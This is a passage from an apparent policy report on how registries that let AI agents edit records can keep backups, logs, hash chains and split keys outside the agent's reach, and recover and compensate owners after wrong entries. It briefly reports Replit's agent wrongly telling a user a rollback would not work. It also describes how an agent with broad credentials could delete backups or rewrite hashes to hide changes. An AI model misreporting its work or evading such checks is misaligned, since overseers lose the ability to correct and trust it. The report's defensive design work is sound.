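Since a 2016 reform, the Civil Code has exempted municipalities from making the second copy if their computer systems meet conditions set by decree. This saves a lot of paper, but it removes the copy that another institution held. An exempt municipality would need another copy held outside its control before it let an AI agent write to its registers.

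Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, Estonia keeps copies of ten important databases in a data centre there, including its land, population and business registers, so that the state can keep working even if it loses its data centres at home. Estonia controls the servers, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent. Copies also helped Ukraine restore its registers after a cyberattack, as the next section describes.

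Distance gives less protection against an agent. If an administrator in Tallinn can delete both the Estonian copy and the Luxembourg one, an agent with the administrator's credential can too. The French arrangement is better in this respect because the town hall has no authority over the court.

### A custodian who reports to the client

American investment advisers pose a risk to their clients much like the one an AI agent poses to a registry. They decide what to buy and sell with other people's money, so a dishonest or careless adviser has many chances to lose it. The Securities and Exchange Commission's custody rule, Rule 206(4)-2, generally requires an adviser with access to clients' money or securities to keep them with a "qualified custodian", usually a bank or a broker.

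The adviser must have good reason to believe that the custodian sends each client a statement at least every three months. An adviser who also sends statements must urge the client to compare them with the custodian's. An independent accountant generally has to verify the assets once a year, without warning and on a date that varies irregularly from year to year. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the Commission within one business day.

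The Commission tightened the rule in 2009, after the discovery of Bernard Madoff's fraud. Madoff's firm held its clients' accounts and sent clients statements listing trades that had never happened. The rule still has exceptions, such as allowing an adviser's own affiliate to act as custodian if it accepts extra checks.

A land registry could copy all three parts of the rule. A separate office would hold a second copy of the register and use it to send each owner a yearly extract. An auditor would arrive unannounced, pick some titles at random and compare the live entries with the second copy and the original deeds. The auditor needs the deeds because a second copy made from the register repeats any mistakes in the register.

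### Slovakia's four backups

On 5 January 2025, attackers hit the office that runs Slovakia's land register with ransomware, which encrypts data so that attackers can demand money for the key. The law firm Kinstellar's *Ransomware attack on Slovakia's Real Estate Register causes nationwide outage* (2025) explains that this is the country's only register of property rights and that a buyer owns a property only once the sale is registered. All pending sales stopped. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Slovakia Hit by Historic Cyber-Attack on Land Registry*, Bratislava also could not issue parking permits.

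Early accounts of the backups conflicted. Property Forum's *Slovak real estate cadastre malfunctions after cyber attack* relayed a report by the Slovak technology site Živé.sk that the registry lacked comprehensive backups. CIJ Europe's *Hackers target Slovak Land Registry in major cyberattack, data recovery uncertain* cited the same site's claim that the office had not made regular automated backups. But on 10 January, a state secretary said the office had backed up all the data.

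Four days later, opposition politicians met the heads of the land office and the national security authority. One of the politicians, Ján Horecký, said afterwards that the office had four backups and that the attackers had compromised only one, according to *Opposition*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR. Another, Ján Hargaš, said the latest backups dated from Friday 3 January and might not be complete. The count of four is second-hand. It doesn't necessarily contradict Živé.sk, because an office can have four copies without a reliable routine for making them.

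The state did not pay the ransom, and accounts of its size also differ. Horecký said the attackers wanted €12 million, while press reports gave a seven-digit sum in dollars, meaning less than $10 million.

Horecký argued that the office could guarantee working data by comparing its backups. Comparison can expose a backup that attackers altered after staff made it, but not a false entry that was already in the register, because all the later backups would contain it.

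The office first published the data as it stood on 3 January. On 28 February, 54 days after the attack, it resumed services with up-to-date data, using backups and improvised solutions, according to TASR's *Land-registry Services with Updated Data to Be Restored on Friday*. Sound copies don't guarantee a fast recovery. State auditors had found that staff needed 12 outdated, unconnected systems to process an electronic application (Supreme Audit Office of the Slovak Republic, *Land registry deposits delayed*, 2025), so restoring the data was probably only part of the work.

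The auditors also complained that staff had to print every electronic application. This was wasteful, but ransomware can't encrypt paper, and the printouts may have been useful as a record of recent changes. Kinstellar advised owners to collect their contracts and old title deeds, and to check their entries for missing mortgages or wrong plots once the register was back online. An owner with a wrong entry would have needed this evidence, because Slovak law presumes the register is correct until someone proves otherwise.

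Several other state institutions then tested their defences against outsiders, according to TASR's *NBU*, a summary of the security authority's report on 2025. Such tests can find ways to break in, but they don't necessarily show whether one administrator account can delete every backup. The land office kept the same security contractor, as Galjuš reports in *After Hacker Attack, Land Registry to Be Protected by Same Company*. A registry that relies on one contractor should keep at least one full copy of its records beyond that contractor's control.

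### One computer room in South Korea

On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries away from the servers to make the centre safer when a battery caught fire. The fire destroyed a computer room. The government first counted 647 halted systems and later corrected this to 709. Restoring them all took 95 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

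The worst loss was G-Drive, an online drive that held 858 terabytes of officials' working files and had no outside copy. The newspaper's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* put the number of actual users at 125,000, but the same newspaper's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reported that about 191,000 officials in 74 agencies had lost files. The larger figure may include people who had access but rarely used the drive.

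G-Drive was not an authoritative registry, and the interior ministry said another system also held the documents officials had submitted for approval. But the personnel ministry had reportedly kept all its work on the drive.

The interior ministry said that G-Drive was "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and that, unlike other systems, it had no backup. In September 2026 state auditors found that the data centre had also left some of the fire agency's data out of its backups, according to the South Korean newspaper Herald Business (2026). The centre said it did this because the files were large and had no fixed structure.

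It is less clear how well the centre had protected everything else. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reported that 95 of the 96 burned systems had backups. But the auditors found that 237 of the 709 systems kept their original data and backups in the same computer room. Herald Business writes that the fire destroyed both copies for all 237, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 96 burned systems. The systems may have shared storage, or the two counts may measure different things.

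The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won, almost six times the data centre's estimate of 59.7 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Their figure includes costs to society, such as lost working time. Leaving G-Drive out of the backups saved storage, but in hindsight the saving does not seem worth the risk.

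*AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan from South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), calls for the most important systems, including the resident register, to run in two data centres at once. If one centre burned down, the other could carry on within an hour. This gives little protection against a wrong command, because a system that keeps both centres identical also applies a deletion in both. The plan therefore treats off-site backups as a separate task, even for systems that have a standby. A registry that uses an AI agent needs both a standby and backups, and the backups have to include older versions.

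### Storage that refuses to delete

A registry can make a backup very hard to destroy by keeping it offline or in a form that nobody can change. CSBS, the association of US state bank supervisors, recommends that banks ideally keep at least one such backup.

Several cloud providers sell storage that prevents a file from being deleted or overwritten until a set date. AWS's version, Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, someone with a special permission can still delete the file early. In compliance mode, nobody can shorten the period, not even the account's main administrator, and the only way to delete the file early is to close the whole AWS account. A registry would therefore still want a copy with another provider.

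The lock on a backup has to last longer than it takes people to notice a mistake. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false police tip in its logs, so in a similar case a 90-day lock would have been long enough, but not a 30-day one. For errors that take years to surface, the registry could also lock one backup a month for much longer.

If backups have no fixed lock, deleting them can require approval from several people. Under a three-of-five rule, the storage system sends each deletion request to five named people and carries it out only if three approve. Each person should confirm on their own device, because an agent that finds all five passwords in one shared file could give every approval itself.

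Delayed deletion, which Railway now applies to volumes, also works for keys. AWS makes customers wait 7 to 30 days before it destroys an encryption key. The key stops working during the wait, so any program that still needs it fails, which gives staff a chance to notice. The registry should send a warning to someone outside the operator's team, because the operator may have ordered the deletion by mistake.

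### How a hash chain reveals a changed entry

A hash chain reveals changes to records but, unlike a lock, does not prevent them. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. In a chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from both the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry normally alters all the hashes after it.

The following example uses a very simple hash. Starting from a hash of 0, the program multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the title number and the mortgage in thousands, and keeps the last three digits. The last two columns show what happens if someone later changes the second mortgage from 150,000 to 50,000.

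| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Calculation after the change | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Title 118, mortgage of 200,000 | 0 × 7 + 118 + 200 = 318 | 318 | 0 × 7 + 118 + 200 = 318 | 318 |
| 2. Title 305, mortgage of 150,000 | 318 × 7 + 305 + 150 = 2,681 | 681 | 318 × 7 + 305 + 50 = 2,581 | 581 |
| 3. Title 412, mortgage of 90,000 | 681 × 7 + 412 + 90 = 5,269 | 269 | 581 × 7 + 412 + 90 = 4,569 | 569 |

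If an agent changes only the mortgage, a checking program calculates 581 for the second entry, finds 681 in the log and raises an alarm. But an agent that can also edit the hashes can make the whole chain look correct by replacing 681 with 581 and 269 with 569.

The registry can prevent this by sending the latest hash to an outside office. If the office received 269 before the change, it can tell that a chain ending in 569 is not the one it saw. The office never has to see the names or mortgages. A newspaper can serve the same purpose. Surety, a time-stamping company, began publishing its hashes in the New York Times in 1995.

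Someone can easily change a record without changing the simple hash. For example, the hash stays the same if they raise a title number by 10 and lower the mortgage by 10,000. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character hash. Nobody has publicly shown two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

The outside office also needs frequent new hashes. The example register records 300 changes an hour. If it sends a hash once a day, someone could rewrite up to 2,400 recent entries before the office has anything to compare them with. An hourly hash reduces that to about 300.

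A hash chain can't prove that an entry was true. If the agent misread a deed and entered 150,000 for a mortgage of 250,000, the hash of entry 681 would confirm only that nobody had changed the figure since. The chain also can't reveal a command that never reached the log. The program that passes on the agent's commands should therefore write the log, so that the agent can't leave anything out.

### Custody in the example register

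Suppose an operations team runs the example register and its agent on one cloud provider. The national archive keeps a second copy on its own machines, with dated older versions. The archive's program fetches new entries every night with a credential that can only read the register. If the registry sent the entries, it would need a credential for writing to the archive, which the agent might find.

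The audit office receives a continuous copy of the agent's log, and a court receives the hourly hashes. The registry encrypts its backups with a key split into five shares, any three of which can rebuild the key. The operations team holds two shares, and the archive, the audit office and the court hold one each. The team therefore needs an outsider's help to open a backup, and the three outsiders can open one without the team.

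| Asset | Who may read it | Who may write to it | Who may delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live register | Agent, staff and, in part, the public | Agent and staff, new entries only | Nobody for single entries; an operations administrator and an archive official together for tables and disks |
| Nightly backups | Operations team, with an outside key share | Backup program, new files only | Nobody for 90 days, then the storage system |
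| Archive's copy | Archive staff | Archive's own program | Two archive officials together, after 30 days |
| Log of the agent's commands | Correction team and audit office | Program that passes on the commands, new lines only | Nobody for ten years |
| Hourly hashes | Anyone | Logging program, new hashes only | Nobody |
| Backup key | Any three share holders together | The same | The same, after 30 days |

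The second table covers three kinds of failure. The agent may make a destructive change, the operator may go bankrupt or lose control of its accounts, and the cloud provider may lose the data or close the account.

| Asset | Who restores it if the agent fails | If the operator fails | If the cloud provider fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live register | Correction team, or operations team from a backup | Archive, from its own copy | Operations team, from the archive's copy |
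| Nightly backups | The agent can't delete them | Archive supplies its copy instead | Archive supplies its copy instead |
| Archive's copy | The agent can't reach it | The operator can't delete it | The provider doesn't hold it |
| Log of the agent's commands | Audit office | Audit office | Audit office |
| Hourly hashes | Court | Court | Court |
| Backup key | Any three share holders | Archive, audit office and court | Any three share holders |

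The archive's copy can be a day old, so after a serious failure staff would have to replay up to 2,400 changes. The audit office's log covers only the 2,000 changes made by the agent, so the registry should log the 400 made by staff in the same way.

### What divided custody costs

Repairs take longer when several people have to agree. If the operations team needs four hours at night to reach an outside key holder, the register may open late, and each working hour it stays closed delays 300 changes. Most corrections don't need the backup key, because the correction team can cancel a mistaken entry with a new one. The delay matters mainly after a large loss, when taking an extra hour to be careful may be worthwhile anyway.

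Splitting a key can make losing it more or less likely, depending on how many shares are needed to restore it. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing what they hold in a given year, and the losses are unrelated. If one holder has the whole key, the registry has a 5% chance of losing the backups. If the key is split into five shares and all five are needed, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If any three of the five are enough, it falls to about 0.1%, because at least three holders would have to lose their shares. These figures don't hold if three of the shares are in the same safe, because they could be lost together.

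Each extra copy also gives thieves another place to find personal data. After the Slovak attack, Hargaš said there was no guarantee that nobody had misused citizens' non-public data. Encryption reduces this risk for the backups, but the archive must be able to read its copy.

Locked backups also conflict with orders to remove data. If a court tells a civil registry to remove an entry that unlawfully reveals an adoption, the registry can close the live entry to readers at once, but it can't remove the entry from a locked backup. It could keep a separate list of such orders and apply them again whenever it restores a backup. The data would still be in the backup until the lock expires, so the registry should set the lock no longer than it needs.

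The extra storage should be affordable. The example register would take up 2 terabytes at 5 megabytes for each title and its scanned deeds, compared with G-Drive's 858 terabytes. Staff time is probably the larger expense, and a small municipality may not have enough people to divide the jobs. It could ask a neighbouring town or a regional archive to hold its second copy.

Divided custody relies on people who judge independently and are personally liable. A clerk who wants to falsify a record has to persuade an archivist who could go to prison for helping. AI agents don't meet these conditions, because copies of one model tend to share mistakes and none of them is liable. Giving one agent the live register and another the backups doesn't really divide custody, so people outside the operator's team should control the backups and keys.

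## Restoring the register and repairing the harm after a wrong change

Even with backups that an agent can't delete, staff will find it hard to remove the agent's mistakes from a register that other people have kept using, and some of those people may already have lost money or a house.

### The order of work

A registry can write down the procedure in advance so that nobody has to invent it at midnight:

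1. Stop the agent by revoking its credential, and hold any proposals, certificates and payments still waiting in a queue.
2. Preserve the evidence by copying the damaged register, the logs, the agent's instructions and anything in the agent's own memory. Suspend the automatic deletion of old backups.
3. Find out from the logs which entries are suspect and who has seen them.
4. Decide whether to restore the whole register or reverse only the agent's entries.
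5. Try the restoration on a copy, check the result and then apply it to the live register.
6. Re-enter valid work that the restoration removed or the interruption delayed, with its original dates.
7. Tell the owners and lenders affected, and anyone who received a wrong certificate or search result.
8. Compensate people who can't get their right back.

Staff shouldn't take the agent's word for what it changed or what they can recover. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Logs can help staff check the agent's account, but only if they contain enough detail. Ding and colleagues point out that software can reverse an agent's effects only if it records them when the agent acts. In most of the systems they surveyed, an operator who finds that an agent relied on a false record has no complete list of the decisions to repair.

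A fault usually begins before anyone notices it. If staff spot a wrong entry at two o'clock, they can work back hour by hour, checking 30 of the agent's entries from each, until a sample has no errors. If 10% of an hour's entries were wrong, a sample of 30 would miss them all only about 4% of the time.

The registry also has to repair the agent, because rerunning the applications with the same faulty instructions will probably produce the same wrong entries. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends a recovery package that can include the agent's earlier configuration, the versions of its tools and the steps for restoring its memory.

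### How Ukraine brought back its registers

On 19 December 2024, a cyberattack that Ukraine attributes to Russia shut down the registers of the Ukrainian Ministry of Justice, which manages about 60 state databases. The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack* reports that property sales, gifts, leases and mortgages stopped. Sales and long leases were impossible without the real estate register, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025).

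Some legal work continued on paper. Notaries could still do tasks such as certifying wills and powers of attorney or opening an inheritance case, then enter the details in the register later, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *How to prepare the necessary documents* (2024). They couldn't do anything that required checking who owned a property or a company. A buyer can't safely pay for a house without knowing whether the seller owns it. Civil registry offices went back to paper books, and almost 1,400 couples applied to them in six days, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian notaries fully resume work after Russian cyberattack* (2024).

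The ministry brought the registers back in stages.

| Date | Registers restored | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December | Powers of attorney, inheritance and special notarial forms | Notaries had five business days to enter what they had done offline |
| 4 January | Births, marriages, deaths and name changes | Staff had to enter the paper records |
| 9 January | Companies and other organisations | Some decisions had to wait for registers that were still offline |
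| 20 January | Real estate, claims on movable property, debt enforcement and others | Enforcement officers had to enter new claims on property |

Civil registry staff entered more than 36,000 records in the first five days, according to UNN's *All paper records entered into State Register of Civil Status Acts* (2025). The ministry said they were able to work this quickly because the offices had started keeping paper records immediately after the attack. When the company register returned, staff accepted all applications but suspended the deadlines for those that depended on other registers, Komersant Ukrainian's *Another state registry launched in Ukraine today* (2025) reports. The government also automatically extended employees' expiring exemptions from military service, according to dev.ua.

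The real estate register returned last, and even then the ministry limited notaries' and registrars' access. Ukrainian News' *Access of notaries and state registrars to State Register* (2025) explains that enforcement officers first had to update the encumbrances (claims and restrictions on property). If sales had resumed earlier, a debtor might have sold a house before a creditor's claim appeared in the register.

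On 22 December the ministry expected full restoration within two weeks, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Full restoration of state registries expected within weeks* (2024). The restoration took 32 days from the attack.

The hackers who attacked the Ukrainian Ministry of Justice's registers claimed to have destroyed all the data they reached, including backups in Poland (Kryzhnyi, *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack*, 2024). But the justice minister said that no data were lost (Interfax-Ukraine, *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack*, 2025). If that is true, at least one usable copy survived, though officials don't appear to have said publicly where it was. In April 2025, Ukraine decided to require backups of state databases on its own territory, while still allowing further copies abroad (National Security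 and Defense Council of Ukraine, *Cyberattack on the Ministry of Justice and «Ukrzaliznytsia», Ukraine's Digital Sovereignty*, 2025).

A registry recovering from an agent's mistake could follow the same order of work, especially restoring claims on property before sales resume. It could also use paper records and longer deadlines. But it probably wouldn't need to close the whole register, because it can cut off its own agent by revoking a credential, whereas Ukraine had to assume the attackers might still have access. In the example register, 1,000 suspect entries wouldn't justify closing all 400,000 titles.

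An agent's mistakes are also harder to deal with than the attack on Ukraine's registers. That attack was obvious within hours, but false entries look normal, so people keep relying on them. Restoring a backup in Ukraine erased little or no new work, because nobody could add entries to a register while it was offline. After an agent's mistake, staff may have been adding valid entries for hours, and restoring a backup would erase those too.

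### Restoring everything or only the agent's entries

Suppose the agent in the example register starts misreading a form at ten o'clock and staff notice at two. In those four hours, the agent makes 1,000 entries and staff make 200. The agent gets 100 of its entries wrong, but nobody knows yet which ones.

To restore the whole register, the operations team returns it to its state just before ten. This removes all 1,200 entries, of which 1,100 were correct. If the log contains the 200 staff entries in full, software can replay them in minutes. Otherwise the clerks need four hours to redo them. The clerks also have to process the agent's 1,000 applications again, which would take 20 hours at their usual pace of 50 an hour, or two and a half working days with no time for new applications.

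To reverse only the agent's work, the correction team finds everything entered under the agent's credential since ten o'clock and cancels it with 1,000 new entries. The staff entries stay in place, but the clerks still have 1,000 applications to redo. The team could instead flag the agent's entries as doubtful and cancel only the wrong ones. Checking all 1,000 would take ten clerks about four days at 20 minutes per entry. If the log records which form each entry came from, and the misread form accounts for 150 entries, the clerks could check those in five hours.

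| | Restore the whole register | Reverse all the agent's entries | Check one form and reverse the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries removed | 1,200 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct entries removed | 1,100 | 900 | 0 |
| Staff entries to replay or redo | 200 | Only those that depend on a reversed entry | Only those that depend on a wrong entry |
| Agent's applications to process again | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
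| What the log must show | Each staff entry in full | Which entries the agent made | Which entries the agent made, and from which form |

The agent therefore needs its own account. If it shares one with the clerks, the registry can't tell from the log which entries the agent made, and has to check or remove all 1,200.

Later entries can also depend on a wrong one. Suppose the agent wrongly transferred Anna's house to Ben, and a clerk then entered Ben's mortgage on it. *Transaction Log Based Application Error Recovery and Point In-Time Query* (2012) explains that a database has to undo dependent transactions in reverse order, so staff would have to cancel the mortgage before reversing the transfer. But they shouldn't cancel the mortgage automatically, because Ben's bank may have lent the money in good faith.

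There may not be many such cases. If staff worked on titles at random, on average fewer than one of their 200 entries would be on a title that the agent had changed since ten. The real number would be higher, because a house that has just changed hands is more likely to get a new mortgage.

The number of entries that depend on a wrong change can grow while staff are still looking for them. *Design and Evaluation of A Data Partitioning-Based Intrusion Management Architecture* (2018) describes a system that briefly stops other transactions while it works out how far the damage has spread. A land registry with 400,000 titles, 1,000 of them suspect, could stop changes to those 1,000 and leave the rest open.

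Restoring the whole register from a backup makes the most sense when the agent has deleted the database or when nobody can tell which entries the agent made. A full restore also erases correct entries that clerks made after the backup, such as the registration of a new buyer, and the registry may have no legal power to remove them.

A backup can still help with a selective repair if the team restores it alongside the live register. If an agent gives all 400,000 titles the same postcode, software can copy the old postcodes from the backup without changing any later transfers or mortgages.

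### Tests of recovery after later changes

In one test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the second writer's work, in all four versions of the test. A more careful program compared the file before the agent's edit, the file after it and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later work all four times. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

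In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also deleted the new row, and a comparison with the original would not have detected the loss.

The undo command can remove the wrong change. In a test with Git, a program that records versions of files, it removed whichever change came last. A colleague had made another change after the agent's, so the colleague's change dropped out of the recorded history and the agent's stayed.

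A conditional undo avoids overwriting later changes by reversing an entry only if it still has the value the agent gave it. For example, if the agent replaced Bank A with Bank B on title 118, the command could be `UPDATE titles SET lender = 'Bank A' WHERE title = 118 AND lender = 'Bank B'`. If a clerk has since entered Bank C, the command changes nothing. In every database test of such commands, they correctly restored the old value or kept the later one. In an append-only register, software could check the same condition before adding a cancelling entry.

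These were a few small, prepared examples, and nobody changed the data during the undo. They show that an exact restoration can erase later work, but not how often this would happen in a working register.

A registry also shouldn't rely on an agent to write its own undo scripts. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an open model 600 tasks that involved changing the software setup in which an agent runs and writing a way to undo each change. The change worked in 478 cases, but in 197 of those the undo failed when tested from a range of starting states.

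Ordinary attempts to repair these 197 scripts all failed. Many needed undo commands that the model didn't have, such as one that restores components to their original order. Once the model had these commands, it repaired 142 of 143 such scripts. The changes were to an agent's own configuration, which is quite different from a land register, but the result suggests testing every undo script from more than one starting point.

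### Rehearsing the restoration

Alexey Grigorev had backups of his course platform but had never fully tested them. A registry can test its backups with a drill on an isolated copy of the register. In the drill, a script makes 50 wrong entries during an afternoon of ordinary changes. Some of the wrong entries are on titles that staff later change again. The recovery team gets the logs but not a list of the errors, and has to find and reverse them without losing the later work.

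A recovery drill is more realistic if it includes legitimate changes made after the mistake, which the backup tests by Kaya and colleagues did not. Waghmare and Sufi recommend measuring both whether the mistake is gone and whether those later changes remain.

The time limits in this table are invented for the example register.

| What to measure | How to measure it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
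| Time to stop the agent | From the alarm until the database rejects its commands | More than ten minutes |
| Time to restore | From the alarm until staff can safely make entries on the affected titles | More than one working day |
| Errors remaining | Compare the register with the script's list | Any error that the team hasn't at least flagged |
| Valid entries lost | Compare the register with the log of staff changes | Any missing entry that the team hasn't listed for re-entry |
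| Accounts and permissions | Compare them with a list saved before the drill | Any unexplained difference |
| Dependence on one person | Run the drill without the usual database administrator | The team can't finish |

Accounts need a separate check after a restore because an intruder may still have access even when the data is correct. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, the stray administrator account remained on MySQL and MariaDB because the backup covered only the application's own databases. Restoring PostgreSQL to an earlier point in time removed the account.

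The registry could run this drill every month and rebuild the whole register from the archive's copy once a year. It should also repeat the monthly drill after changing the database software or the agent's model or permissions, because any of these changes can break a script that used to work. If a drill fails, the registry should suspend the agent's write access to the live register until the team passes a repeat. The registry let the agent take some actions without approval because it assumed staff could undo them, and a failed drill casts doubt on that assumption.

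### What English law pays

A recovery drill cannot return a house that now belongs to an innocent buyer. In England and Wales, *Land Registration Act 2002, Schedule 8* (2002) requires the registrar to pay compensation, called an indemnity, to people who suffer loss because of rectification of the register, or because of a mistake whose correction would amount to rectification. The indemnity can be due even if the registrar leaves the mistake uncorrected, but only after the registrar has decided whether to correct it.

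HM Land Registry says people can claim compensation for a mistake in the register even if nobody was at fault or the mistake was unavoidable. In one of its examples, someone removes a mortgage from the register in error, and the owner then sells the property without repaying the loan. The lender may be able to claim what it is still owed. An owner or lender harmed by an AI agent's wrong entry therefore wouldn't have to prove how the model went wrong.

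The claimant gets nothing if the loss results even partly from their own fraud, or entirely from their own lack of proper care. If their carelessness caused only part of the loss, the registrar reduces the payment. They generally need the registrar's consent before incurring legal costs they want to recover. If they can't agree with HM Land Registry, they can go to court within six years of when they knew or should have known about the claim.

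The cap on compensation for the value of a lost house depends on whether the registrar corrects the mistake. Suppose Anna's house was worth £300,000 when the agent transferred it to Ben, and £360,000 when the registrar decides the case two years later. If Carla, who bought the house from Ben, keeps it, the law caps Anna's claim for its value at £300,000, the value at the time of the mistake. HM Land Registry adds simple interest at one percentage point above the Bank of England's base rate. With a base rate of 4%, two full years of interest would be £30,000, leaving Anna £30,000 short of the price of a similar house. If Anna gets the house back instead, the law caps Carla's claim for its value at £360,000, the value just before the correction.

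The scheme costs little compared with the property it protects. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) records payments of £2,441,709 on 775 claims, up from £1,623,932 on 745 claims the year before. The 2025-26 payments equal about 53 pence for each of the 4.6 million applications the registry processed. Errors or omissions in register entries led to 80 claims costing about £910,000.

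Fraud and forgery cost slightly more, about £933,000, but on only five claims. One forged transfer accounted for £580,183 of that. HM Land Registry had paid less than £400,000 on four such claims the previous year, according to its 2025 publication *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales*. A few cases can therefore change the annual total considerably.

The 80 claims about register entries cost an average of about £11,400 each. If all 100 wrong entries in the example led to claims of that size, four hours of misreading by an agent would cost about £1.1 million, nearly half of what HM Land Registry paid in the whole year. Staff could avoid most of those claims by reversing the entries the same afternoon.

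Closing the register for repairs can also cost people money, but Schedule 8 doesn't list a closure as a ground for indemnity. A seller who lost a buyer during a closure would probably have to ask for a discretionary payment, which HM Land Registry sometimes makes when its poor administration has caused a loss.

### Who pays for an agent's error

If an agent makes a mistake in the register itself, the registry would normally pay the owner first. Schedule 8 lets the registrar recover the money from anyone whose fraud caused or substantially contributed to the loss. A misreading by the agent isn't fraud, so the registrar can use this power only if someone tricked the agent.

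The registrar can also take over any claim the owner had against someone else and use the registry's own rights, such as those under a contract. HM Land Registry recovered £112,192 under its statutory rights in 2025-26, less than 5% of what it paid out. It recovered £399,185 the year before.

If a contractor operates the agent, the compensation the registry can recover will depend largely on the contract. The contractor may argue that the registry gave the agent too much access or that a registry reviewer approved the change. Logs and approval records would then be as important to the compensation claim as they are to restoring the register.

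Recovering much from the model's supplier would probably be harder. Suppliers' standard terms usually limit their liability, often to what the customer paid over the previous year. If the operator paid £100,000 for the model that year and the loss was £1.1 million, the operator or the registry would bear at least £1 million of it. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost private data, so the loss of a legal right to a house would probably fall outside it.

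If a law firm's AI agent makes the error in the deed, the owner has no claim against the registry and has to claim against the firm. If the deed is correct but the agent misstates it in the application and the registry relies on the misstatement, the registry may have to compensate the owner and then seek to recover the money from the firm.

HM Land Registry encourages lawyers and other conveyancers to check identities carefully. If they meet its higher standard and a fraud still gets through, it promises not to claim against them for inadequate checks. It could make a similar promise to firms that check their AI agents' filings to an agreed standard and keep the logs.

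The registry should compensate the owner without waiting for the dispute over liability to end, because it chose to let the agent change the register and the owner had no say. The operator should repay losses it caused by breaking the agreed limits, such as by giving the agent an administrator's credential. A supplier could reasonably be made to pay if it promised to keep a model unchanged and then replaced it without notice. These terms have to be in the contracts before the agent starts work.

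Repair and compensation rely on people working slowly, which keeps the number of claims manageable, and on their being personally liable, which gives them a reason to be careful. An AI agent can make a year's worth of costly mistakes in a few days, and nobody can sue it or make it pay. Before giving an agent write access, the registry therefore has to name an organisation that will pay for the agent's errors, and limit the agent's entries so that the organisation can afford the resulting claims.
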